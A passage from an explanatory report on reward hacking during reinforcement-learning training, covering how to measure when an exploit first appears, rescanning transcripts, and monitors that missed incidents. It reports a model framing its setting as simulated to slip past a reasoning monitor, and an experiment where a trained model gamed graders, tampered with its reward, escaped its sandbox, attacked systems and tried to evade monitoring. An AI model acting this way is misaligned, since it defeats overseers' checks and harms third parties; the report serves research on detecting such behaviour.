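| The flawed task came late | May exploit the task as soon as it sees it | No rollouts on that task or that version of it |

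The propensity is the hardest of these to measure. EleutherAI points out that a run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the exploit's starting rate is so low that almost no rollouts in the whole run would contain it. But for a run of 25 million rollouts, showing through sampling that the rate is below one in 25 million would take 75 million rollouts without the exploit, three times as many as the run itself. A developer can realistically publish only an upper limit on the rate and the number of rollouts behind it. To test whether the flaw was out of the original policy's reach, the developer would also have to start that policy from a saved late situation, such as the finished build in the earlier example.

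The date an exploit was first used has to come from stored rollouts, since the first report may lag far behind it. A late date is the most informative. At 25,000 rollouts per step, an exploit with a propensity of 0.00001 should appear within the first dozen steps or so. If a reliable detector finds no case in the first 100 steps, or 2.5 million rollouts, the average propensity over that period was below about 1.2 in a million. If the exploit later becomes common, it either was extremely rare at first or became more likely for some reason other than its own reward. For example, the policy may have become better at the task, so that more rollouts reach the flaw, or it may have carried over a habit from elsewhere that makes it more likely to exploit the flaw once there.

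Re-scanning transcripts on this scale is feasible. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, some of them from reinforcement learning. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged, about 2 percent. At 25,000 rollouts per step, 481 million rollouts would cover about 19,000 training steps. A grader exploit may be harder to recognise than a network address, but the early part of a single run contains far fewer transcripts.

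The later detector should examine the policy's actions as well as its written reasoning. Anthropic tested its new monitors of written reasoning on the old incidents and found that they would have missed the most serious one. The model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

Anthropic has also tracked a different behaviour over the course of its reinforcement-learning runs: biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to read evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on with the task. It found instances, but their rate did not increase over training, which suggested that the environments were not directly encouraging the behaviour. No developer appears to have published the equivalent for a grader exploit in a production run, with one detector applied to the whole run and a separate count of how often the policy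 reached the flaw. Without this, the published evidence from production runs can support late reinforcement in a few cases, but it includes no confirmed case of an exploit that could appear only once the policy had become more skilled.

### Why a late exploit matters

An undetected exploit wastes training and inflates scores. It may also teach the policy a more general tendency to pursue what the grader rewards instead of what the designers intended, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking.

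To see how far this could go, Anthropic deliberately trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of its own hackable environments. Monitoring had caught policies exploiting some of them in real training runs, and quality reviewers had found the others to be hackable. The model became strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to achieve it. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and third-party systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, give advice on building biological weapons when a grader would reward it, and repeatedly try to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. In the same security simulations, neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

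The experiment shows what heavy exposure to flawed environments can lead to. It did not test a single exploit that appears near the end of an otherwise sound run, and the harm probably depends on how much of the training rewards cheating. Anthropic hypothesizes that flaws it failed to remove contributed to the real incidents of 2026. It also found that adding environments designed to teach good conduct can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward-seeking.

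Not every model trained with automatic graders becomes a reward seeker. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, developed a way to measure reward seeking at successive checkpoints. They fine-tune each checkpoint on artificial documents that describe the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as the user or the law, and then observe which one the model tries to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate their result on Olmo 3, using checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

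Where the tendency develops, it makes late flaws more dangerous. A policy that has learned to pursue a high score is more likely to exploit a flaw the first time it reaches it, so the exploit would need less reinforcement of its own before it became common.
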